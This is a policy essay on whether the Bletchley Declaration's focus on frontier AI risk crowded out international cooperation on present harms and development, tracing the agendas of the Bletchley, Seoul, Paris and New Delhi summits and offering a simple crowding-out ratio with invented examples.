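# The Bletchley Declaration and the AI summits: does a focus on frontier risk crowd out other international cooperation on AI?

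## What the dispute is about and how crowding out can be tested

The Bletchley Declaration is a joint statement on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) that 28 countries and the European Union agreed in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park. Governments held further AI summits in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), and the next is due in Geneva in June 2027. Since the first summit, people who work on AI policy have disagreed about whether focusing on the dangers of the most advanced models leaves less room for other international cooperation on AI. Some think it does, while others think it takes nothing away from that cooperation or even helps it.

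On the first day at Bletchley, delegates split into four roundtables on risk. According to the programme, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), one covered the misuse of advanced models, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, one covered sudden leaps in what the models can do, and one covered the loss of human control over them. The fourth covered elections, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality, all in one session. In the chair's summary, the UK government recorded that participants found the first three subjects "particularly pressing".

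Days before the meeting, critics asked for attention to other problems, such as firing by algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants and biometric surveillance, in an open letter that the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, helped to coordinate. The UK government, which organised the meeting, had already explained why it was leaving most of these out. In a paper introducing the meeting to the public, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), it said it did not wish to minimise misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but considered them "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's own policies. It wanted a small discussion, with around 100 participants, that would complement this work without repeating it.

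Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that the sharpest disagreement at the summit and afterward was over whether a focus on the safety of the most advanced models actively undermines work on more immediate harms. This is a question about cause and effect, and both sides answered it with a claim about what would have happened otherwise. The British government assumed that the other subjects would get enough attention elsewhere, while its critics assumed that a different summit would have given them more.

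### Four terms, and cases that fit more than one

*Frontier AI* means highly capable general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, gave the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples in 2023. These models learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. The definition excludes AlphaFold, a program for scientific research, because it cannot perform such a wide range of tasks. Because the definition is relative to the most advanced models, a model at the frontier one year may be well behind it the next. Some critics objected to the term for this reason. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who called "frontier model" "an undefinable moving-target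 term" that lets existing models escape regulation.

*Frontier risk* is the danger of severe harm from frontier AI, through deliberate misuse or loss of human control. An example would be a person with no training in biology producing a dangerous pathogen with a model's guidance. *Present harms* are the damage that deployed AI systems already do, whether or not they are frontier systems. In a speech in London on the summit's first day, Kamala Harris, then vice president of the United States, gave the example of an elderly man who is removed from his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. "Is that not existential for him?" she asked, as CSIS reported.

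*Development priorities* are what lower-income countries seek from AI cooperation, namely access to computing power, skills, data, and models in local languages, as well as a say in the rules. For example, a health ministry may want an advice service in a language with few written sources but be unable to afford the data or computing time to build one. *AI, Sovereignty, and Global Inequality*, published by the Washington think tank New America, contrasts richer countries' worry about "misuse" with poorer countries' worry about "missed use", the fear that restrictions will keep them from using AI for development. It also records a growing view that this contrast is false, since citizens of poorer countries value rights such as privacy too.

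Many cases belong under two of these headings. Suppose an AI agent, a model with tools that let it carry out a long series of steps on its own, hacks into a bank in a poor country and empties its customers' accounts. If the agent runs on a frontier model, the attack falls under frontier risk. It also falls under development, because the bank probably had too few trained security staff to stop it. A programme to train such staff would address both.

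Deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated pictures, videos or recordings, are harder to classify. They already harm people, but whether they involve frontier AI depends on the tool used to make them. The British discussion paper excluded DALL·E 3, a dedicated image generator, from its definition of frontier AI, but noted that frontier models increasingly produce images, video and sound. Two identical fake pictures of a politician could therefore be classified differently. The governments at Bletchley acknowledged this overlap in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which lists disinformation among the risks that frontier AI may amplify.

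### AI cooperation before Bletchley

Governments had been working together on AI for more than four years by then, mostly on matters the critics cared about. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mainly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles, which it describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A month later, the leaders of the G20, a group of the largest economies, endorsed principles drawn from them.

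The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence followed in June 2020. It brings together governments and several hundred experts to promote responsible uses of AI. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, it began with fifteen members, including India and Mexico but no African country, and has since merged with the OECD's AI work. Its members are now the European Union and 46 countries, of which only Senegal is African. Each member pays €20,000 a year.

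UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture, reached much further. In November 2021 its 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which covers concerns including bias, privacy, surveillance and police use of AI, as UN News reported in *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). States apply it voluntarily, according to its entry in the OECD's policy database, *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

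The last of these initiatives was the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, set up at its summit in May 2023. On 30 October, two days before delegates met at Bletchley, the G7 agreed eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, the National Law Review reported. In a statement that day, the G7 leaders (2023) spoke of closing digital divides and said they looked forward to the British summit. The code, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists offensive cyber capabilities and self-replicating models alongside harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law. So at least one group of governments had put both agendas into a single document before the Bletchley meeting began, which counts against the idea that the two cannot share a text.

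These earlier efforts lend some support to the British claim that other forums already existed to address present harms. But those forums produced recommendations and voluntary codes, and some had narrow memberships. By CSIS's count, nine of the countries at Bletchley (China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates) did not then belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership. For a government such as Kenya's, "existing processes" meant little beyond UNESCO and the wider United Nations.

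### What counts as crowding out

Economists speak of crowding out when, for example, government borrowing leaves less capital for private firms. In AI policy, the term can similarly mean a loss to one priority that would not have happened without the effort spent on another. Three things must be true for a focus on frontier risk to crowd out another priority.

1. The resource is limited. A summit with around 100 places has a limited number of seats. A government's spending on AI is less rigid, because a finance ministry can add to it.
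2. Work on frontier risk took some of that resource. If a new testing body hires all its staff from private companies, it takes nobody from the data-protection office.
3. The other priority would otherwise have received it. Money that the treasury would have spent on roads is no loss to AI skills training.

Accusations of crowding out usually rest on the first two conditions, and the third is the hardest to establish. The third also excludes losses that the focus on frontier risk did not cause, such as a decline in work on present harms after a new government cuts every budget for digital policy.

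A simple ratio expresses the size of the effect:

c = (O₀ − O₁) / F

Here O₀ is the effort that would have gone to other priorities without the frontier work, O₁ is the effort that goes to them with it, and F is the effort on frontier risk. All three must be in the same unit, such as hours of a meeting, members of staff or pounds. A c of 1 means that every unit of frontier effort came at the expense of other priorities, 0 means that none did, and a negative value means that the frontier work drew in extra effort for them. The total loss is c multiplied by F, so even complete displacement is a small loss when F is small.

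Three invented cases show how the ratio works. They involve a ministry that sets up a team of six people to test frontier models, and the unit is one member of staff.

| Invented case | O₀ | O₁ | F | Other priorities' share of staff with the frontier team | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 6 | 40% | 0 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 6 | 40% | about 0.67 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 6 | about 45% | about −0.17 |

In case A, four people work on bias and digital skills, the same number as there would have been without the new testing team. All six testers are additional staff, so the other priorities' share of the staff has dropped from 100% to 40% even though they have lost nobody. In case B, eight people would have worked on those subjects, but the ministry moved four of them to the new team and hired only two from outside. Four people remain on those subjects, and two thirds of the testing team came from them.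 In case C, the testing team attracts so much interest that the minister approves a fifth post for bias and skills that would not otherwise have existed.

In both case A and case B, the ministry ends up with six people on frontier work and four on other work. A falling share for other work therefore does not by itself prove crowding out, because the share depends only on O₁ and F, while crowding out also depends on O₀. The ratio c can also be calculated from the total staff, which is O₀ without the frontier team and O₁ + F with it. If N is the growth in the total, then N = O₁ + F − O₀, so c = 1 − N/F. In case B the staff grew by two, so c = 1 − 2/6. Crowding out thus depends on how much the frontier work enlarged the total, and if the total cannot grow, c is always 1.

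The same calculation can be applied to the Bletchley roundtables instead of the ministry. Three of the four sessions on risk dealt with frontier risk in the strict sense, so F = 3, and if the fourth counts for other priorities, O₁ = 1. If the British government would otherwise have held a general AI summit with all four sessions on those other priorities, O₀ would be 4 and c would be 1. If it would otherwise have held no summit, O₀ would be 0 and c would be about −0.33. The programme is compatible with both values of c, so choosing between them requires a judgement about what the government would otherwise have done.

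O₀ describes events that did not happen, so researchers can only estimate it, and each method has a weakness. They can extend the trend from the years before 2023, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 raised interest in nearly every question about AI, so the old trend probably puts O₀ too low and hides some crowding out. They can compare governments that took up frontier work with governments that did not, but the first group is richer. Budget papers sometimes record a transfer from one programme to another, which is better evidence, though ministers have a strong incentive to present money as new. Experiments provide a direct comparison, because some participants see no message about frontier risk. They can test effects on individual readers' attention but are hardly feasible for diplomacy.

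In overlapping cases, c also depends on how work is classified. Suppose that in case B two of the six testers spend their time on deepfakes made with frontier models. If their work also counts as effort on present harms, O₁ rises from 4 to 6 and c falls from about 0.67 to about 0.33, even though nothing in the ministry has changed except the label on two jobs.

### Where a loss could occur

A focus on frontier risk could crowd out other cooperation in several ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The most visible is agenda time, because ministers in a meeting cannot discuss surveillance while they are discussing loss of control over AI. Public attention may also be limited, if people who read about catastrophe come to care less about discrimination. Places at the summits are limited too, and whoever fills them influences what later meetings discuss.

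Money and staff are easier to count. The question is whether governments funded their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models and research their risks, with money that would otherwise have gone to other AI work. Negotiations may also compete with one another. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, observes that company chiefs attend the AI summits but ignore other forums on AI governance. That would be crowding out only if the chiefs would have gone to those forums had there been no summits.

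Finally, development needs could suffer through missing funds or through rules that hold back useful applications. *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), published by South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, argues that the spread of high-level AI events has created a system that marginalises many of those countries' priorities. On that account, the number of meetings may do as much damage as their subject, and even a summit devoted entirely to development would add to that number.

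## What the Bletchley Declaration says and what it set in motion

### Why the British government chose frontier AI

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023 while visiting Washington. According to the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, dozens of leading experts had warned a week earlier that AI could endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons. Sunak had also met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in May, which the government considered the three most advanced AI companies.

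Sunak also had national reasons. The announcement presented Britain as third in the world in AI, behind the United States and China, and as able to act faster since leaving the European Union. According to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023), he wanted Britain to be the intellectual and geographical home of AI regulation, and perhaps the seat of a global regulator. The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* also mentions a proposal for a global AI watchdog, but the governments at Bletchley did not create one.

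The summit's planned subject narrowed over the summer. In June the UK government spoke of "the risks of AI, including frontier systems". On 4 September it announced a focus on risks that the most powerful systems create or make much worse, such as wider access to information that could undermine biosecurity. Its introductory paper, published on 26 September according to Infosecurity Magazine, concentrated on misuse and loss of control. The government argued that even developers sometimes could not predict what their new models would be able to do, and that the models could reach many people, including some who wished others harm.

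Sunak (2023) gave a fuller explanation in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, six days before the summit. He said the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and they were competing to build the best models quickest. He did not want them "marking their own homework", and he thought only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He described loss of control as the most unlikely danger and told the public not to lose sleep over it, but he thought the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act even if the chance was small. This argument does not depend on frontier risk having been the largest source of harm in 2023.

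Sunak also opposed a rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. A focus on frontier risk suited this position because governments could start testing and studying models without passing laws. A summit on biased hiring software or biometric surveillance would probably have faced more demands for binding rules, since people already understood those harms fairly well.

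The UK government knew the case for a broader agenda. Its discussion paper for the summit covered unreliable information, disrupted labour markets and bias alongside misuse and loss of control. The paper compared AI to carbon emissions. In both cases, a company does not bear all the harm it causes, so it spends too little on prevention. This is a good argument for government action, but it applies to a biased loan model as much as to a model that helps someone make a weapon. The government also held 24 consultation events. It reported that participants broadly agreed with the frontier risks on the agenda but also raised deepfakes, discrimination, job losses and autonomous weapons. The government still left such subjects to other forums.

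### The text from beginning to end

The Bletchley Declaration begins with the benefits of AI. It names public services, food security, science, clean energy, biodiversity and climate as fields in which AI could help to achieve the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations targets for reducing poverty and protecting the environment. It also notes that AI systems are already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice.

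The governments then turn to risks in daily life. They list human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias, privacy and data protection as matters that need attention, and add the danger of manipulated or deceptive content. They call all of these "critically important" and affirm "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". They welcome "relevant international efforts" to address them, but do not say who will do so.

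The declaration then addresses "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI. The governments include in the frontier some narrow AI, meaning programs built for a single task, if it could cause harm comparable to that of the most advanced general models. They attribute the risks to intentional misuse and unintended problems of control, and are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They see a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and say it is "especially urgent" to better understand these risks and possible responses.

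In the declaration, the governments promise to work together on the "broad range of risks posed by AI" through existing forums and other initiatives. They say that countries may classify risks according to their own circumstances and laws, and should consider regulation that is proportionate and favours innovation. For frontier risk they go further, promising to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation, to bring in more countries and to use future AI safety summits for this purpose.

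The declaration mentions developing countries in a single sentence. The governments note the importance of bridging the digital divide, the gap between people with and without access to digital technology. They also welcome policies that "could help" developing countries with capacity-building, which means acquiring the people, computing power and institutions needed to use, test and govern AI. The governments then say that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encourage them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities.

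Finally, the governments set out an agenda with two parts, both for frontier risk alone:

- to identify safety risks that concern them all and build shared scientific evidence about them;
- to develop policies in each country according to the level of risk, together with greater openness by companies, tools for safety testing, and expertise within government.

The signatories also promise to support an international research network on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024, the only promise in the text with a date.

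| Subject | How the governments described it | What they promised | Where the work would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms | "Critically important"; necessary and urgent to address | To cooperate on the broad range of AI risks | Existing forums and other initiatives |
| Development priorities | Bridging the digital divide is important | To welcome policies that could help | No particular forum |
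| Frontier risk | Possibly catastrophic; understanding it is "especially urgent" | A two-part agenda and a research network | Existing forums, other initiatives and further summits |

The declaration uses strong language about present harms but sets out no programme of work to address them. It offers even less on development, where it welcomes policies without committing governments to pay for them or carry them out.

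### A division of labour or a ranking of priorities?

The Bletchley governments may have taken on frontier risk because few others were working on it, and left the other subjects to forums that already handled them. Or they may have thought frontier risk mattered more. The imbalance alone does not show which explanation is right, because a conference on fisheries would produce a plan for fisheries even if its delegates thought forests were just as important.

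Several details of the text support reading it as a division of labour. The governments never rank present harms below frontier risk. They place their scientific work within "a wider global approach to understanding the impact of AI in our societies", and they want the research network to complement existing cooperation. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), Britain and other countries also welcomed the Council of Europe's negotiations on the first intergovernmental treaty on AI, which dealt with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A treaty creates legal duties for the states that ratify it, so in this area governments were preparing a stronger instrument for present harms than the one they had just adopted for frontier risk.

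The best evidence that the Bletchley Declaration ranks frontier risk above present harms is the word "especially". The declaration describes addressing present harms as urgent and understanding frontier risk as *especially* urgent. However, the governments were comparing the urgency of tasks, not the size of harms. Someone may think that research into a poorly understood danger should start at once and still believe that a familiar harm is hurting more people.

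The division-of-labour reading also has a weakness, because it depends on other forums to address present harms. The governments name no forum for that work, ask none to report back and set no date to check progress. Frontier risk gained a new venue in the summits and could still be discussed in the existing forums. Countries outside the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership, such as Kenya, also had few other places to raise the issues the summit left out.

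One of the summit's discussions shows that a wider agenda was possible. Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, chaired a roundtable on what the international community should do. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists three priorities from that discussion for the next twelve months. Participants wanted a shared understanding of frontier AI, coordinated research and testing, and partnerships to spread the benefits of AI in ways that narrow global inequality. The declaration's agenda covers the first two but omits the partnerships. Leaving development off the agenda was a choice, because people could discuss it as part of international policy on frontier AI.

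The wording fits an intended division of labour better than a ranking by importance, but the division was uneven. The governments took on new work on frontier risk and trusted others to continue the rest. If others did continue, work on present harms and development lost little.

### What a declaration without legal force can do

The Bletchley Declaration is a political statement, not a treaty. No parliament had to ratify it, no court can enforce it, and it sets up no body to check whether governments keep to it. The governments "affirm", "welcome", "encourage" and "resolve", but never use "shall", the usual word for a duty in a treaty. The declaration therefore doesn't make it illegal for a government to close its AI testing programme, and a worker rejected for a job by a biased algorithm could not sue under its sentence about fairness. Although neither promise is binding, the one to carry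 out a programme of work on frontier risk is firmer than the one on present harms.

A statement of intent can still be useful because governments may accept it when they would refuse legal duties. This probably made it easier for China and the United States to agree to the same words. Officials can also cite a shared definition of the problem in later negotiations. The Australian government (2024), for example, says that the documents agreed at the next summit, in Seoul, build on the declaration. Governments also risk embarrassment if they ignore a public promise, and they kept their promise to meet again in 2024.

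The UK government, as chair, recorded that several participants at Bletchley suggested voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory basis. One proposal was to treat certain models as dangerous until their developers had proved them safe. The participants left such ideas for later summits.

### Which countries agreed to it

By region, the countries that agreed to the declaration alongside the European Union were:

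| Region | Countries |
|---|---|
| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
| Europe | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom |
| Latin America | Brazil, Chile |
| Middle East and Türkiye | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates |
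| North America | Canada, the United States |

After the summit, the government told the UK Parliament that these countries were home to most of the world's population and economic output. But India and China account for a large part of that population, and the list is much less representative by number of countries. It includes three of Africa's more than fifty states and no small island state in the Caribbean or the Pacific. Civil-society groups had separate objections to the guest list.

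New Zealand did not agree to the declaration in 2023 because it was not at the summit, according to RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023). It joined on 23 October 2024. In the New Zealand government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, the technology minister, Judith Collins, spoke of productivity, innovation and economic development as well as safety. Her government evidently saw no conflict between joining an agreement about AI risks and seeking AI's benefits.

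### What else came out of the summit

On 1 November, after four roundtables on risk, participants held four more on what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. The UK government's published summaries contain fairly cautious conclusions about frontier risk. The group on misuse thought that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and similar models made it "slightly easier" for less skilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. The group on loss of control concluded that the models of 2023 posed no existential risk, but there was too little evidence to rule one out for future models. It considered greater restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause.

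The group on AI in society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, used stronger language, describing the societal risks of frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Yet its advice relied heavily on tools governments already had. It said governments should clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI, and build on known methods for keeping people safe online. This fits the British view that other processes could deal with such harms, provided governments used those tools.

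Another group, which discussed what developers should do, said companies should improve their safety policies within months, not years, and that these policies could not replace government standards and regulation. The scientists' group called for safer model designs and for including more regions and languages.

In its summary as chair, the UK government acknowledged that participants disagreed about which risks should come first. It also recorded the view that work on frontier risk and work on existing harms are "not mutually exclusive", and that existing harms deserve the same energy and urgency. As host, the government had an interest in presenting the meeting as harmonious, so the summary is better evidence that participants raised these points than that all were satisfied with the outcome.

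The same document mentions an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa, which Britain announced with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners. Development priorities thus gained support at the summit even though the declaration's agenda did not include them.

On 2 November, Sunak brought together a smaller group to discuss testing new models. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the group consisted of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI. China did not take part, nor did India or any African or Latin American country. The participants agreed that models should be tested before and after release, and that the tests should cover national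 security, public safety and significant harms to society.

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called this a landmark agreement, but the wording is cautious. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in testing and to share results where they can do so safely. The statement does not oblige companies to hand over a model or to delay releasing one that fails a test. The participants said only that they would look to support testing capabilities in developing countries "as appropriate".

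Britain's contribution was its AI Safety Institute, and the United States was setting up its own. The British government planned for its institute to study present social harms, such as bias and misinformation, as well as loss of control.

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. Sunak compared the idea to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) gave the report a "narrowly defined scope". The report's writers would summarise existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier models and make no policy recommendations. Government representatives would advise them, and Britain would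 provide the secretariat. Mexico is on the list of countries supporting the report but not on the declaration's list.

Britain hoped the report would also inform the United Nations' advisory body on AI and complement the work of the OECD and the Global Partnership. But because it covered only frontier AI, those organisations would need other evidence on subjects such as older hiring software or access to computing power. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, an interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The series became known as the International AI Safety Report.

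South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person summit a year after Bletchley. Each new host could change the agenda.

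## How the summit agenda changed from Bletchley to New Delhi

The governments at Bletchley promised to use future summits to work on frontier risk, but each later host chose its own themes. As a result, frontier risk did not dominate the series and leave less time for other subjects. South Korea added innovation and inclusion in 2024, France gave most of its 2025 meeting to the economy and the public interest, and India focused its 2026 meeting on growth, skills and access. Frontier risk returned to prominence in the autumn of 2026, but at meetings outside the series.

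### Seoul: safety with two new subjects

South Korea and Britain held the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The hosts had already dropped "safety" from the meeting's name, and the leaders' Seoul Declaration dealt with safety, innovation and inclusivity together. According to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the declaration and an annex on safety science, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a separate statement the next day.

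In the version of the declaration published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the leaders called for cooperation to protect human rights and privacy and to bridge digital divides "between and within countries". These aims covered both present harms and development priorities, but, much as at Bletchley, the leaders set out no programme of work to achieve them.

At Seoul, the governments went further on safety. In the annex, the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they affirmed the importance of coordinating their research. They also agreed to launch an international network of safety institutes, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported. The same ten countries had met in Sunak's smaller group on testing at Bletchley, so innovation and inclusion were added to the agenda while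 work on frontier risk continued among the governments that had started it.

The ministers' group was broader. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Chile and Mexico among its supporters. Compared with the Bletchley list, it adds Mexico and New Zealand but omits China, Brazil and Ireland.

South Korea has large chip and software companies, so it had good reason to want innovation on the agenda. Its choice also answered some of the criticism of Bletchley. The United States supported the safety work in Seoul as it had at Bletchley, so the change can be explained without American pressure or a dramatic incident.

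### What the companies promised in Seoul

The most specific promises in Seoul came from companies. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, sixteen developers each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu AI. Each company would explain in its framework how it assessed severe risks from its most advanced models, what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If it could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model.

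Suppose a company promises not to release a model that could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. It tests a new model and finds that the model can do this, so it adds safeguards, such as filters that block questions about pathogens, and tests again. If experts can still get the instructions out of the model, the company has promised not to release it. But the company sets the threshold, runs or commissions the tests and interprets the results, so it could choose a very permissive threshold and still keep its promise.

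The promise to publish is the easiest to check, and companies partly kept it. Most of the large American developers had published a framework by the Paris summit, although xAI's was only a draft. Several smaller signatories had published nothing. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has kept the more demanding promise to stop, because they would have to know about models it never released.

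Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted governments at the Paris summit to turn these voluntary commitments into requirements. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, reports that he also wanted companies to share their test results with the public. The governments adopted neither proposal.

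### Paris: investment, work and the public interest

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France divided the work into five streams: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, the whole subject of Bletchley, now fell mostly under the stream on trust.

More than 100 countries took part. In the final text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the Canadian Prime Minister's Office published in English, the participants listed six priorities. They wanted:

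- to make AI more accessible and reduce digital divides;
- to ensure that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
- to help innovation thrive and avoid concentrated markets;
- to shape the future of work for the better;
- to make AI sustainable;
- to coordinate international governance.

To carry out these priorities, the founding members launched a platform and an incubator for AI in the public interest, to support work on data, computing power, skills and audits. The participants also planned a network of observatories on AI and jobs, and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. Energy had not been a topic at the earlier summits. The governments at Bletchley had named no forum for present harms. The Paris participants acknowledged many forums by name, including UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the African Union,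 but did not assign any of them a task.

The Paris statement contains little on frontier risk. Its supporters praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the commitments made there, but added no new ones. Tegmark called the vague pledges "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration", according to Olson. He thought the summit should at least have dealt with the security concerns in the International AI Safety Report, published in full less than two weeks before.

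The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reports that 58 countries supported the statement. The United States and the United Kingdom did not. US Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Olson doubts that this explains the refusal, since the statement regulated almost nothing. She suspects that the US government was more worried about China, where DeepSeek had just released a cheap model that performed about as well as the latest version of ChatGPT.

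The British government gave nearly the opposite reason. A spokesperson said the text did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" and was too weak on the harder questions of national security. According to The Brussels Times, the government also cited the "national interest". Britain's complaint about security resembles the one critics had made about Bletchley, that the host's priorities left too little room for another urgent problem, but this time the neglected problem was security.

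France had economic reasons for its choice of subjects. At the summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Union presented a €200 billion plan, of which companies were to supply €150 billion. A host seeking investment in data centres has little reason to devote a summit to why governments might need to stop a model's release.

American policy is a weaker explanation for the text itself. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks before the summit, and Vance's speech showed that the new administration was hostile to regulation. But Washington refused to support the statement, so France is unlikely to have written it to suit the Americans. Its emphasis on inclusion, sustainability and international governance fits French and Indian aims much better.

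### New Delhi: skills, access and growth

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had used his role as co-chair in Paris to argue that the technology must not leave the "global South" behind. His government then hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. In the New Delhi Declaration, the participants arranged their aims under seven pillars, which India called "chakras". Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describe them as:

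- human capital, meaning education and skills;
- wider access to AI for social empowerment;
- secure and trusted AI;
- resilient and energy-efficient AI;
- science;
- the democratisation of AI resources;
- economic growth and social good.

Most of the practical results were guides and platforms for sharing experience. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* mentions a platform on using AI for social inclusion, voluntary principles and a playbook for training workers, and similar guidance on energy-efficient infrastructure. The whole declaration is non-binding, so a health ministry could use the guidance to plan staff training, but nobody would be obliged to pay for it.

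AI companies also made voluntary commitments in New Delhi, this time about data on how people use their models. Governments could use such data to see which jobs are changing and to identify some present harms, but not to decide whether a new model is too dangerous to release. Like the summits, the companies' commitments had shifted from the capabilities of future models to the effects of existing ones.

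Press reports differ on how many governments endorsed the declaration, but their totals can be reconciled. On 21 February India announced 88 endorsers, which its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, broke down into 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The two organisations appear to be the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency, both listed in The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, as India's IT ministry explained in Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), bringing the total to 91 endorsers (89 countries and two organisations). The Indian government's magazine, New India Samachar (2026), still gave 91 in the second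 half of March.

More than three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration as had endorsed Bletchley's, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom. The United States and the United Kingdom had rejected the Paris statement, yet they accepted a text that contained even less on frontier risk. This suggests that the lack of attention to security had not been an absolute obstacle for Britain. The Trump administration presumably found a voluntary text about growth and access easier to accept than one in which governments spoke of coordinating global governance.

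India's interests explain the New Delhi agenda fairly well. India has well over a billion people, many languages and a large IT workforce, and it had announced its concern for poorer countries a year before. Investment mattered too, since Deccan Chronicle reports that the summit ended with major investment commitments. American policy may have made it easier to leave out frontier risk, but India had enough reasons of its own to put development first.

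### Counting the priorities in the four texts

A simple count makes the changes easier to compare. It assigns each item in the governments' own list of priorities to one column. The leaders at Seoul made no such list, so the count uses the three aims of their declaration instead.

An item counts as frontier risk only if it concerns the dangers of the most advanced models. It counts as a present harm if it names damage that deployed systems do to people, and as development if it concerns access, skills, resources or inclusion. General calls for safe or trustworthy AI have their own column. Everything else, including growth, science and energy, counts as "other".

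| Final text | Items | Frontier risk | General safety or trust | Present harms | Development | Other | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 58 countries |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 89 countries and two organisations |

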